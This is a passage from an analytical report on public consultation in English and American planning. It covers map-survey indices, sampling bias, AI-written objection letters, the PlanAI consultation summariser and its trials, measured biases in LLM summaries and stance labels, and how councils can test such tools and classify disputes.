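| Markers against homes (O) | 8 | 12 |
| Value markers (V) | 5 | 40 |
| Smaller camp divided by larger | 8/8 = 1 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Index using values | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.25 × 40 = 10 |
| Index using preferences only | 1 × 16 = 16 | 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 |

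The meadow scores twice as high as the car park on the index that uses values, although four in five of the people with a preference about the meadow are on the same side. On the index that uses only preferences, the car park scores about four times as high as the meadow. Neither ranking is wrong, because a place scores high on the first index when people value it highly but are not unanimous, and on the second when many people disagree about what to do with it. The supplier that chooses which index to build into an assistant therefore decides which site officers will worry about.

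The choice also mattered in Lapland, where the correlation between the two indices was 0.85 for recreation facilities but only 0.30 for reindeer herding. Both indices picked out all seven mining and ski sites that the researchers had expected to be controversial. One was an exploratory mining project that the base map did not label, which is some evidence that participants were not just reacting to the labels. But finding known disputes is a fairly easy test. A council would also want to know how many of the other high-scoring cells later had disputes, and how many disputes arose in low-scoring cells.

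A low score can be badly misleading. If 20 people mark the meadow against homes, none mark it for homes and there are 40 value markers, the index is 0.1/20 × 40, or 0.2. An officer might conclude that building on the meadow is uncontroversial, when everyone who took part opposes it and a planning application would start a dispute. The data also leave out the people who might want to live there.

### Who fills in a map survey

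Few map surveys come close to representing a whole population. In Lapland, only about 2% of the randomly chosen households responded, 54 people in all. Brown and colleagues suggest that this was because of a single letter without a reminder, poor rural internet connections and an elderly population. These respondents mostly mapped the same way as the volunteers, but they were more likely to mark places for more mining. With so few of them, the survey could have missed moderate differences between the groups. On a national forest in the United States, by contrast, volunteers leaned towards extractive uses while randomly chosen households preferred amenities.

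Salminen, Hausner and colleagues (2025) summarise the trade-off between random and volunteer samples in *Optimizing recruitment in an online environmental PPGIS*. Random samples get low response rates and tend to over-represent groups such as middle-aged, educated men, while volunteer samples are cheap and large but have unknown biases and poorer data. An analyst can at least compare a random sample's respondents with the people invited, which isn't possible for volunteers recruited through a Facebook link because nobody knows who saw the link and ignored it.

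The survey format also matters. *Geo-questionnaires in urban planning* reports that recruiting through social media in two Polish cities brought in too many young people, and that adding paper questionnaires made the sample more representative. In *An evaluation of internet versus paper-based methods*, Pocewicz, Nielsen-Pincus and colleagues (2012) got a higher response on paper than online, and paper respondents marked an average of 43 places, compared with 18 for online respondents. The two groups marked much the same areas, though, so an unrepresentative sample does not always distort the map.

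In a survey in Lapland that asked people to place markers on a map, 70% of residents' markers about tourism development were for more of it, compared with 82% of visitors' markers and 50% of those from people with holiday homes. The combined percentage therefore depends on how many people from each group the survey recruited. An assistant should keep the groups on separate map layers so that officers can see how their views differ.

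Some interests cannot be marked on a map. A family on the waiting list may care a great deal about rent and the number of bedrooms, but not about which side of the railway it lives on. With no memories of the meadow, it has no reason to mark it. Residents can object to homes in every cell without saying where the homes should go instead. A survey could ask each participant to place a fixed number of homes, say 500, in the town. This would show which sites people mind least, but it assumes that the town should take that many homes, which some participants will dispute.

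### Objections written by AI

Writing an objection letter used to take some effort, and AI has removed most of it. Objector, a British service launched at the end of 2025, analyses a planning application and ranks the possible grounds for objection by their likely impact. According to Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*, users can then pay £45 for a kit of letters, reports, videos and speeches, and the service offers bespoke help with larger developments. Rival services exist, and some residents use ChatGPT.

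The output can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Planning Portal relayed reports of objections that cited court cases and appeal decisions that do not exist. Objector's makers say they limit such errors by cross-checking the results of two AI systems. That should catch some mistakes, but both systems may make the same one, and looking up each citation in a database of judgments would be a better check. The problem extends well beyond objectors. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) cites a barrister's tracker that had recorded more than 66 confirmed or suspected cases of invented citations in British courts and tribunals by June 2026.

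The other complaint is about volume. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes an application in the Midlands that drew more than 500 emails from one resident, all apparently written by AI. They included a 160-page critique, full of errors, of a 35-page transport statement. Duck quotes Paul Smith, who runs the land company Strategic Land Group, as saying that a single scheme can now attract thousands of long objections written from similar templates. Smith's business depends on planning permission, and these examples show that floods of letters happen, but not how often.

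Another objector accidentally sent the council an entire conversation with ChatGPT, which gives a rare view of how such a letter is written. The first draft covered the resident's own concerns. The resident then asked whether there was anything else to add, and ChatGPT offered several more grounds that the resident does not seem to have worried about before, including flooding, harm to heritage and the combined effect of successive developments.

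If a language model suggested the flood risk raised in a resident's letter, the letter is still usable as evidence about the site, because an officer can check whether the risk is real. But it is almost worthless as evidence of what the resident cares about. An assistant that reports from such letters that "flooding was a major concern for residents" may be describing what a language model tends to write.

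Objector's founders say that they "level the playing field", according to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*. They have a point, since developers have always bought professional help, and Duck notes that they now also use AI for planning statements, heritage assessments and financial viability documents. It would be hard to justify letting a developer's consultant use a language model but not a neighbour. But this argument covers only developers and neighbours. A would-be tenant could pay the same £45 for a letter of support, but she has little reason to, since one letter is unlikely to get her a flat. Cheaper letters therefore mostly amplify the views of people who already had a reason to write.

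Official responses have concentrated on disclosure and repetition. Since September 2024 the Planning Inspectorate has asked people to declare any use of AI in their evidence, name the tool and take responsibility for accuracy. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons want councils to accept representations only if they come with a declaration about AI. North Norfolk's council has its own disclosure policy, which exempts spelling and grammar checkers. Taylor (2025), answering for the government in *Planning*, told Parliament that representations on major infrastructure projects must come from a real person and give reasons, and that repetitive submissions, "however produced, could be disregarded under the legal rules". The answer did not cover ordinary planning applications.

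Requiring people to declare their use of AI may make them read what they send. But officers cannot reliably detect undeclared use, so the burden falls on honest people, including those who use AI because they find formal English difficult. A word limit is easier to enforce and applies equally to everyone. It puts an officer's time ahead of a resident's wish to be thorough, which seems right if the limit cuts off a transport critique at 160 pages, but less clearly right if it does so at three.

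Planners can also mistake AI-generated opinions for those of residents. Raymond, Nummi and colleagues (2025), in *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning*, warn that such opinions could distort consultations, particularly online ones. Of the 34 Finnish planners they surveyed, 78% had never used AI in public participation, so many of the people who would have to spot generated opinions have little experience with AI in consultations.

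### Correcting for who is missing

Random sampling addresses the imbalance most directly, but councils seldom use it. A planner at the consultancy PlaceMakers (2025) recalled only two random-sample surveys in a career of more than 25 years. Cost is one obstacle. At Lapland's response rate, a council would have to invite 20,000 people to get 400 replies, and those replies would still come only from people who chose to answer. Reminders, paper forms and payment all raise the response rate but add to the cost. Random sampling therefore makes sense for a local plan or a large estate but not for a loft extension.

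A random sample also gives every resident's opinion equal weight, however little the decision affects them. Suppose the town has 40,000 adults, of whom 40 live in the terrace behind the car park. A sample of 400 would on average include fewer than one of them, so the survey could describe the town well and still miss the people who would lose sunlight. A council can survey the terrace separately and report both results without merging them into one percentage.

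Reweighting is cheaper because it uses the responses that the council already has. The analyst gives each respondent a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the respondents. In Arlington, each renter who spoke would get 0.39/0.22, or about 1.77, and each homeowner 0.61/0.78, or about 0.78. Suppose, since the figures by tenure are not known, that 40% of the renters who spoke supported new housing and 10% of the homeowners did. Then

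unweighted support = 0.22 × 40% + 0.78 × 10% ≈ 17%

reweighted support = 0.39 × 40% + 0.61 × 10% ≈ 22%

The correction is modest even though renters in this example are four times as likely to support housing. Weighting by tenure could not raise total support above 40%, the level among the renters who spoke. Reweighting works only if those renters think like the ones who stayed at home, but people who go to a meeting about a building usually have a particular reason to. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it depends more heavily on a few people. Here the 85 speakers would give about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones.

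An analyst who weights the responses has to choose which population to match and on which characteristics. Matching the sample to the town's residents by age would have changed little in Massachusetts, because age did not predict opposition. Weighting also cannot represent a group with no respondents. If the analyst matches the sample to the town's residents, people who would like to move there get no weight.

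The council could recruit a paid panel of 200 people, some from the terrace, some from the rest of the town and some from its housing register. Paying each of them £30 per survey for four surveys a year would cost £24,000 in payments alone. Payment makes it easier for people with little spare time to take part, and unlike an LLM playing a tenant, a real household can say what it wants. But *Evaluation of an online (opt-in) panel* (Brown, Weber and colleagues, 2012) lists incomplete coverage of the population, low response within the panel and self-selection as problems with commercial panels that anyone can join. Choosing the quotas is a value judgement, because a panel with 50 places for people on the register and 20 for the terrace gives a different answer from one with the numbers reversed. The council should therefore publish the quotas and report each group's answers separately.

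The most practical way to handle AI-written letters is to count reasons instead of letters. An assistant would record "the side streets will fill with parked cars" once, attach the best evidence for it, and note how many separate addresses raised it. Five hundred emails from one resident would then add only whatever new points they contain. According to *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, officers already treat comments this way.

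The method deliberately ignores strength of feeling, and elected councillors may not share that value judgement. Somebody also has to decide when two reasons are the same, such as whether "overshadowing" and "a dark kitchen" belong together. A tally of distinct reasons would also be biased. In Massachusetts, opponents were more likely than supporters to raise traffic, flooding, safety and the environment, while supporters were more likely to raise affordability. A list with those four reasons against a scheme and only affordability in its favour would look like a strong case for refusal, even if several hundred people need homes. The assistant should therefore list the reasons without adding them up.

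## Summarising consultation responses

Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the planning service for Cambridge and the district around it, receives about 9,500 comments from 3,000 people and organisations in a typical local plan consultation. Processing them can take up to 450 officer days, according to the Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*. Councillors rely heavily on the report summarising the comments, so the person or AI system that writes it strongly influences which comments affect the plan.

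### How PlanAI works

The service and the University of Liverpool developed PlanAI to take over the summarising. Green, Lord and colleagues, in *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, describe how it works:

1. The software removes personal information from each representation.
2. Classification models look for harmful content, such as swearing, discriminatory language, violent comments and mentions of self-harm, and keep it out of the results.
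3. An LLM writes a short summary of each representation.
4. A second AI model compares the summary with the original. If they diverge, the tool revises the summary and checks it again, and it stores the text only once the models agree.
5. The tool writes a report on all the representations together, with an executive summary and a longer list of points for and against the document. Citations link each point to the representations that made it.
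6. The tool analyses which areas the representations came from and how the number varies with deprivation.

The last step is new to the service and helps officers see which neighbourhoods have sent few responses. But it describes areas rather than the people who respond, and the only letter from a poor estate may come from its best-off household.

Accounts differ on what kind of model this is. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes a bespoke LLM trained on 15 years of Cambridge's consultation data. Green and colleagues, who built the tool, say it uses existing OpenAI models. They refined it by running it on 100,385 past representations and comparing the results with officers' published summaries. A buyer should find out which account is right, because a supplier that relies on another company's model may have to replace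 it, and the old test results may not hold for the new model.

Green and colleagues also state that the design makes it impossible for the tool to invent representations, miss key points or mislead, which is too strong a claim. An officer can catch an invented point by following its citation, but citations don't help the officer find points the tool left out. The second model should catch some omissions, but it may miss the same things as the first.

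### Sixteen minutes against 18.5 hours

In January 2025 the service tried PlanAI on three live consultations about planning guidance on the Cambridge Biomedical Campus, planning obligations and health impact assessments, according to Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025). Officers took 18.5 hours to summarise the responses in the usual way, and PlanAI took 16 minutes. Lord (2025), in *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI*, gives the number of submissions as 320, which works out to about three and a half minutes per submission for the officers and about three seconds for PlanAI.

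The whole job took officers 65 hours because they also had to process and respond to the submissions. Even instant summaries would have cut that total by only 28%. The service has promised that planners will keep reading every submission, so the tool saves them time on writing but little on reading.

The service found no noticeable difference in quality between the two sets of summaries, except that the tool sometimes included points the officers had left out. This is weak evidence, because the service had helped to develop the tool it was judging and Green and colleagues give no error rate.

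The housing ministry then paid for a trial with five more authorities: Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%, but only for one part of the process. Some authorities needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format the data and rerun the tool until the output was usable.

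Greenwich had three months to process 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and revise its plan. Its officers found that PlanAI had attached some comments to the wrong policies, and overlaps between the policies made this worse. A wrong tag can matter as much as an omission, because if the tool files a comment about parking at a housing site under "transport", the officer rewriting the policy for that site may never see it.

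In Greater Cambridge's latest local plan consultation, about 5% of the roughly 1,280 respondents (about 64 people) opted out of AI summaries, and officers analysed their responses by hand. These responses may account for far more than 5% of the text, because the people who distrust such tools are not a random group. *Public and Stakeholder Consultation on the use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, by Green, Lord and colleagues, reports that planning agents and others who often submit representations were the most vocal sceptics in two focus groups. If officers don't merge the manual summaries into the main report, people will have less influence because they opted out.

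Plymouth, South Hams and West Devon tried a different tool, from the engagement company Commonplace, to sort survey responses from more than 1,400 residents by theme, location and sentiment. The government case study *Plymouth, South Hams and West Devon improve analysis with AI* reports that the tool cut processing time by 66%, saving up to ten minutes per response. The survey asked for short answers, and the councils have not yet tried AI summaries on long technical submissions. They also found that under-35s and people in deprived areas were still under-represented, a problem that faster analysis does not correct.

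### What happened to Representation 4

Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* contains five pairs of summaries from the 2025 trial, each with one version by an officer and one by PlanAI. For a request to build a bridge over a ditch, the two versions are nearly identical. In two other pairs, PlanAI's version is much longer and includes details the officer left out, such as a complaint that a new car park will add to congestion.

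The two summaries of Representation 4, which concerns the Biomedical Campus, hardly overlap. The officer recorded one complaint, that paragraph 4b.1 of the draft guidance says very little about improving the existing hospital, Addenbrooke's, and mostly copies national policy. PlanAI's summary doesn't mention paragraph 4b.1 but lists criticisms of five earlier paragraphs, including that the guidance calls Addenbrooke's world-leading without evidence and is wrong about whether two new hospitals have approval.

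The mismatch may have an innocent explanation. Officers often split a long submission and log each part under the paragraph it concerns, so the officer may have recorded the other five points elsewhere. But PlanAI's summary would still lack the point about 4b.1, unless the tool had received only the part of the submission about the earlier paragraphs. In that case the summaries cover different texts, and we can't judge their quality by comparing them. If the officer and the tool both had the whole submission, each missed most of what the other found. The service published this pair as an example of the tool's standard, so someone should have noticed and explained the mismatch.

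### Is the summary impartial?

A report that reduces thousands of comments to a few pages has to leave out most of the text, and the choice of what to keep can help one side. MHCLG Digital describes PlanAI's output as "an impartial account of all responses", with no advice and no weighting of views. This is partly fair, because PlanAI has no personal stake in the outcome and isn't asked for a recommendation. Lord also points out that human readers have biases of their own, such as remembering the latest submissions best.

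Grouping is one such choice. Suppose that 180 people comment on the flats proposed for the car park and each makes a single point. Sixty mention parking, 45 the need for homes, 30 light, 25 privacy and 20 noise. In a list of all five, parking comes first and the need for homes second. If the tool groups light, privacy and noise as "living conditions", the list is also accurate, but that heading comes first with 75 comments and the need for homes drops to third.

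The order of the list matters too, because a councillor with ten minutes will read only the top. A tool could sort points by the number of people who raised them, by policy, or by how much they matter in planning law. Sorting by number puts a widely shared worry about parking above a single report of a flooded basement, and sorting by importance in planning law may do the reverse.

In the five-authority trial, some of PlanAI's thematic reports did not at first distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that few had, so the developers had to adjust the tool. Summaries without numbers are already common in planning. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Consultation Statement Appendix 4* (2026) records that "a number of comments offered broad support" for the draft plan, a phrase that leaves the number unclear.

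Numbers also need careful reading, because one person can make many comments. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Consultation Statement* (2026) gives these figures for three of the plan's sites.

| Site | Respondents | Comments | In support | Objecting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grange Farm | 356 | 1,202 | 54 | 806 | 342 |
| Cambourne North | 142 | 410 | 16 | 95 | 299 |
| Cambridge Biomedical Campus | 67 | 405 | 3 | 21 | 381 |

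Cambourne North and the Biomedical Campus attracted almost the same number of comments, but twice as many people wrote about Cambourne North. At Grange Farm, the table does not show how many of the 356 respondents made the 806 objections. In one place, the statement mixes up people and comments by attributing 8,415 representations to 8,415 individuals and organisations. Cambridge City Council's *Updated Greater Cambridge Local Plan published ahead of final public consultation* (2026) puts the number of respondents at just over 1,280.

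The filters are harder to notice because they act before anyone reads a summary. A tenant who writes that years in a damp, overcrowded flat have made her think of harming herself is giving evidence of housing need, but PlanAI's content filter looks for such passages. It may also catch a resident's account of the racist abuse he hears in an underpass, quoted to explain why the route needs lighting. Redaction could also lose evidence if it treats "my son uses a wheelchair and can't cross Mill Lane" as personal information and removes the problem with the crossing too. Green and colleagues do not say whether the content filter drops a phrase or a whole representation. A council could avoid losing this evidence by sending everything the filters remove to an officer.

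Giving every submission the same weight is also a value judgement. Stakeholders in the focus groups generally believed that some submissions were more important than others and worried that an AI tool might not identify which. Some of these stakeholders write submissions for a living, so this view serves their interests. But it is reasonable in some cases, such as when the Environment Agency submits a flood model and forty residents submit one sentence each.

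### Minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well LLM summaries cover unusual opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tariffs and tipping, and had LLMs summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on criteria including how well it reflected their view. The researchers named the resulting dataset DeliberationBank, trained a small model to predict the human ratings, and used that model to score summaries by 18 LLMs.

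The researchers then used software to pick out the most unusual opinions on each question. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the summaries represented each opinion, these scored about 0.036 lower than the others. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the difference was only 0.001. The shortfall for unusual opinions was similar for all 18 models, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040.

A gap of 0.036 looks tiny partly because the human raters' five-point scale covers only half of the researchers' scale. The gap is equivalent to about 0.3 of a point out of five. On two of the questions, the researchers also measured the gap between people who believed their opinion differed from most Americans' and everyone else. That gap was 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 of a point, but only about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

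Some shortfall is reasonable, since a summary of 1,000 opinions should give less space to a view that three people hold. The scoring model may also be worse at recognising an unusual opinion in a summary, which would exaggerate the gap. But in planning, unlike in an opinion poll, a single comment can change the decision if it reveals a real problem with the site. The average shortfall of 0.036 could arise because summaries shorten every unusual opinion a little, or because they omit a few entirely, which is much worse for planning.

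The researchers also asked ordinary LLMs to rate the summaries, and the correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This somewhat overstates the models' failings, because only one person rated each item and two people might not have agreed closely either. PlanAI's second model also has the easier task of comparing one summary with one text. Still, a council should not accept an LLM's approval as proof that a summary is fair.

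The summaries' scores rose as the models were given more opinions but levelled off at about 100, far fewer than the 9,500 comments in a typical Greater Cambridge consultation.

### Order, language and party

Studies disagree about whether a comment's position in the input affects how well a summary represents it. The DeliberationBank paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but its own test, with two models and up to 1,000 comments, found no meaningful effect. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found a clear effect. The researchers had five LLMs summarise 50 European Parliament debates. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech.

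Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the end of the debate and left out many speakers in the middle. GPT-5 showed much less of this bias.

The two studies probably differ because they measured different things. If a summary of 1,000 short opinions omits number 500, the score barely changes, because someone else has usually made the same point. A summary of a debate has to attribute each argument to a named speaker, so another speaker's argument can't replace one it leaves out. A consultation contains both kinds of material. A summary can omit one of two hundred letters about parking and still cover its point, but if it omits the only letter about a culvert, that point is lost.

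Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias. The bias shrank when the models first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, then summarised each heading across all the speeches before writing the final text. PlanAI also summarises each representation separately, so it may be less prone to order bias than a chatbot that receives them all at once. But if a tool builds its report from the individual summaries, any point they omit will be missing from the report too.

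Other biases persisted. Speakers of languages with less text online fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Most of the models, including both Claude models, also covered left-of-centre parties more fully, mainly by leaving out more of what the other parties had said. A reader who checked every statement in the summary might therefore find nothing wrong. The Cambridge focus groups suggested that residents could write in their first language and let AI translate. This would help some people to take part, but given the language result, officers would need to check that the summary includes these residents' points.

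### Support mistaken for opposition

Some tools also label each comment as support or opposition. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), a study of online posts, news and council meetings in ten American cities, suggests that these tools may find too much opposition. Three trained people labelled 1,698 texts about homelessness, and the study compared the majority's labels with those of six LLMs. One label was "not in my backyard" (NIMBY), for people who oppose having housing or services near them.

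Every model used the NIMBY label too often. The excess averaged 11.5 percentage points and ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4 to 27.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that a council could run on its own computers for privacy. The human labellers had found only 42 NIMBY texts, about 2.5% of the total, so even GPT-4.1's excess of 4 points makes this kind of opposition look more than twice as common as it is.

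In one case, five of the six models applied the NIMBY label to a pro-housing Reddit post whose author complained that everybody wants affordable homes but nobody will give up a two-car garage and a backyard. The models seem to have relied on superficial cues. Housing vocabulary was more common in the texts they wrongly labelled NIMBY than in those they correctly left alone, and question marks were about three times as common. The models also missed many factual claims, which would make residents look less informed as well as more hostile.

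These texts are about homelessness in the United States, and English consultation letters are more formal, so the error rates will differ. A council can avoid much of the problem by having respondents tick "support", "object" or "neither" on the form and counting the ticks. For letters and emails without a tick, officers should check a sample of the labels before publishing percentages.

### Checking a summariser

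A council can test a summariser on a copy of an old consultation before relying on it. The Local Government Association expects running PlanAI on a full local plan consultation to cost £1–£3, so councils can afford to repeat the test. The tests mainly require time from the people who read the results.

The most useful test is to plant comments and see which ones survive. Officers could write 40 of them, 20 that repeat common points in new words and 20 that each raise something nobody else has mentioned. Some should be angry or badly spelt, some should support new homes in the form of a question, and at least one should be deep inside a long technical report. Recall is the share of the planted points that appear in the final report:

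recall = planted points found / planted points

Suppose the report contains 19 of the 20 common points but 13 of the 20 rare ones. Recall is then 95% for common points and 65% for rare ones, and the difference measures how much worse the tool treats unusual views. With only 20 rare points, their true recall could plausibly lie between 43% and 82%; with 100, the range would narrow to between 55% and 74%. Officers should also look for each missing point in the earlier outputs to find out whether a filter, the individual summary or the final report dropped it.

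To test whether the order of comments affects the summary, officers can shuffle the comments and run the tool again. LLMs often produce slightly different text from the same input, so officers should first run the tool several times without shuffling. Order is a problem only if the list of points changes more between shuffled runs than between unshuffled ones.

The report should list each reason once, with its citations and separate counts of the people who raised it and the comments they made about it. "Side streets will fill with parked cars: 60 people, 140 comments" can then appear next to "basement at number 9 floods: one person, one comment, photograph attached".

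Green and colleagues recommend that officers review a sample of the summaries in live use. The sample has to be fairly large. If one summary in 50 omits an important point, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of including none of the faulty summaries. A sample of about 150 reduces that chance to 5%. Officers should read the original before the summary, because a fluent summary can make it harder to notice what is missing.

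Respondents are the best judges of whether a summary reflects what they meant. Greater Cambridge already emails them summaries of their responses, and they can ask for changes. In its latest local plan consultation, it also offered an instant summary that respondents could amend before submitting. The council could record how often people make changes and what they add, to keep a running estimate of what the tool misses. The estimate would be too low, since many people will not read the summary closely and those who struggle with written English are probably the least likely to correct it.

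Checking individual summaries does not catch omissions from the final report. To catch those, the council could email each respondent the lines of the report that cite them. It could also list every representation that the report never cites and have an officer read those first.

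## Telling disputes that can be settled from those that cannot

The reasons for and against the proposed flats on the car park involve several kinds of dispute. One resident expects the block to push up her rent, another thinks people will look into her bedroom, and a third will lose the winter sun in her garden. Evidence might settle the dispute about rent, and frosted glass might settle the one about privacy, but the third resident would still lose her sun. An assistant that treats all three alike may ask councillors to decide something an architect could have resolved, or keep searching for a compromise that does not exist.

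### Sorting the points in a letter

An officer or an assistant can sort each point by asking these questions in order:

1. Would the dispute end if both sides accepted the same facts?
2. Could a different design protect the objector without making anyone else worse off?
3. Would the objector accept something in return for the loss, and will somebody actually provide it?

If the answer is no each time, the interests are irreconcilable. Facts come first because nobody can design around a harm of unknown size. Design comes before payment because paying for a harm that an architect could avoid is wasteful. One letter can contain every kind of dispute, so the assistant should classify each point separately rather than classify the person who wrote it.

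| Kind of dispute | What an assistant can do | Signs that it has misfiled the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about facts | Find studies or measurements, give a range, explain how well they fit the site | People accept the finding and object as strongly as before |
| Conflict that a better design removes | Generate designs and calculate the effects on every group | The new design moves the loss to somebody else |
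| Conflict that compensation removes | Estimate losses, list who would pay whom, record what they pay | The money goes to the wrong person, or the loser refuses a firm offer |
| Conflict that remains | Set out the options and who loses under each, and leave the choice to officials | New evidence, a new design or an offer changes somebody's position |

A consultation form can test whether evidence could settle a dispute. For example, it could ask people who mention rents whether they would support the flats if nearby rents did not rise. Some will answer tactically, but if most say no, better evidence about rents will not end the dispute.

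### Do new flats raise the rents around them?

New flats could lower nearby rents, or raise them by drawing in richer households and better shops. Comparing streets with and without new buildings does not settle which effect they have, because developers may choose areas where rents are already rising.

*Supply Shock Versus Demand Shock* (Asquith, Mast and Reed, 2020) compares places that differed mainly in where or when a new building went up. It covers market-rate rental blocks of at least 50 flats in low-income areas of 11 American cities, using advertised rents from 2013 to 2018. One comparison is between homes within 250 metres of a new block and homes 250 to 600 metres away. If rents rose from $1,000 to $1,040 in the inner area and from $1,000 to $1,100 in the outer one, this method would attribute the $60 difference to the block.

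Comparing rents in two areas could miss a change that affects both, such as the whole neighbourhood becoming fashionable. The researchers therefore also compared homes near blocks finished in 2015 and 2016 with homes near blocks finished in 2019, after the rent data ended. Under both methods, and a combination of the two, nearby rents were an estimated 5–7% lower than they would have been without the new blocks. The published version, *Local Effects of Large New Apartment Buildings in Low-Income Areas* (2023), gives a figure of about 6%.

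For a tenant paying £1,000 a month, 5–7% would be £50–£70. But the new blocks slowed the rise in rents and did not necessarily reverse it, so a tenant whose rent went up after a block opened may be wrong to blame the block.

Asquith and colleagues cite two New York studies that disagree. Li found that large new buildings lowered the rental income of buildings nearby, even though more restaurants opened. Singh found that each new unit built in response to a 2006 property reform raised nearby buildings' rental income by over 2%, relative to a declining trend. Been, Ellen and O'Regan reviewed the broader evidence on housing costs in 2019 and concluded that more supply lowers prices and rents or slows their growth, as they recall in *Supply Skepticism Revisited*.

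The car park differs from the sites that Asquith and colleagues studied. When they included neighbourhoods of all income levels, they could not distinguish the effect on rents from zero. They also followed rents for only three years after each building opened, and their data on advertised rents may under-represent the cheapest homes. An assistant could fairly tell councillors that a fall of a few per cent is plausible, that a rise is less likely but possible, and that the best evidence comes from much larger American cities. If it writes "new housing lowers nearby rents by 6%", it presents an average from those cities as a forecast for this town.

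### When people do not believe the evidence

Many people do not expect more homes to lower prices. In three surveys of urban and suburban Americans, only 30–40% did, according to *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024). The published version, *The Folk Economics of Housing* (2025), gives the share as a quarter to a third. Respondents understood other markets much better. For example, 85% predicted that a shortage of new cars would raise used car prices.

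These beliefs about housing were weakly held. People who took more than one of the surveys gave answers that were barely more consistent than guesses. They were much more consistent in blaming developers and landlords for high prices. An objector who writes that the flats will raise rents may therefore be expressing distrust of the developer, which a table of rents will not address.

The survey questions were about a large increase in homes across a whole region, while Asquith and colleagues measured rents within a short walk of one building. An assistant has to work out whether an objector means the whole region or the area near a new building. Hankinson's renters, who supported more homes citywide but opposed them nearby, had good reason to separate the two.

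Information changes some minds. Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY?* (2024) quotes results from an experiment by Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija in which several kinds of message increased people's understanding of housing markets and their support for looser land use rules. The effects were 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past roughly 6–12% of the other respondents. The messages affected homeowners as much as renters, but did not significantly change how many people wrote to lawmakers. In *Can Economic Fact-Checking Remedy Incorrect Beliefs About Housing Markets?* (2025), Nall writes that new economic evidence is unlikely to persuade committed sceptics.

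The most effective message in the experiment was a video from a campaign group. A council's assistant should not copy it, because the council has to consider the application with an open mind. The assistant should give the evidence and its limits, even if that persuades fewer people.

### Designs that remove a conflict

Suppose the first drawings for the car park show a block of 40 flats that would shade ten gardens for most of the winter. The assistant tries moving the lift tower to the road side of the block. The building still has 40 flats and costs the same, but it would now shade only six gardens. If nobody else is affected, four households no longer have a reason to object. Removing the top storey would stop the block shading the other six gardens, but it would also remove five flats, so other people would lose out.

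Economists call an option Pareto-efficient when no other option is better for someone and worse for nobody. Once a design is Pareto-efficient, the architect can help one group only by making another worse off. But an assistant can establish that a design is Pareto-efficient only relative to the designs it has tried and the effects it has measured. It can easily try another hundred layouts, so planning officers should be slow to accept that no design can resolve a conflict when the developer has drawn only two.

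A redesign can also seem to remove a conflict because the assistant has overlooked somebody. The lift tower may now block light to flats across the road, whose residents did not comment because the first drawings did not affect them. Or the change may cost £300,000, which the developer recovers by providing fewer affordable homes. After each change, the assistant should recalculate the effects on every group in the stakeholder register, including the households that would move in.

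### Could pay and do pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed ways to judge changes that help some people and harm others. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, as cost-benefit analysts now use it, a project passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay them.

Suppose the top storey is worth £150,000 in total to the developer and the five households that would live there. The owners of the six gardens would each accept £10,000 for the loss of sun. The winners could pay the owners £60,000 and still be £90,000 better off, so the storey passes. It passes by the same margin whether or not they actually pay. Payment would leave the owners with no remaining loss, but without it six households each lose something worth £10,000 to them.

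Defenders of the test argue that if a government approves every project that passes, most people will gain more often than they lose. This argument is more convincing for a country's whole programme of public works than for a row of houses beside a station, where the same households may lose each time somebody builds.

The result also depends on how analysts ask about the loss. A retired owner with little money might pay only £2,000 to keep her sun but refuse to give it up for less than £40,000. If all six owners answered as she did, their combined loss would be £12,000 on the first measure and £240,000 on the second, and the storey would pass only on the first. Choosing between the two questions is a value judgement, because the first treats a garden without sun as the baseline for measuring gains and losses, while the second treats the sun as already hers.

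Some developers offer benefits in return for support through a community benefit agreement, a contract with local groups that usually promises jobs, affordable homes or money. These agreements are most common in the United States. In 2001 the developers of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center in Los Angeles agreed to make a share of its homes affordable, put money into parks and aim for most of the jobs to pay a living wage. The weak point of such agreements is the choice of which groups sign. Critics of a 2005 agreement for the Atlantic Yards scheme in Brooklyn objected that some of the groups that signed had received money from the developer.

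Compensation paid to a community as a whole may leave the people with the largest losses uncompensated. A new park, for example, does not restore daylight to a neighbor's kitchen. Payments for individual homes can also miss the people affected, because if a home is rented, the landlord may receive the money while the tenant lives without the light. An assistant should list each loss beside the person who bears it, and report in separate columns whether the loss could be compensated and whether it has been.

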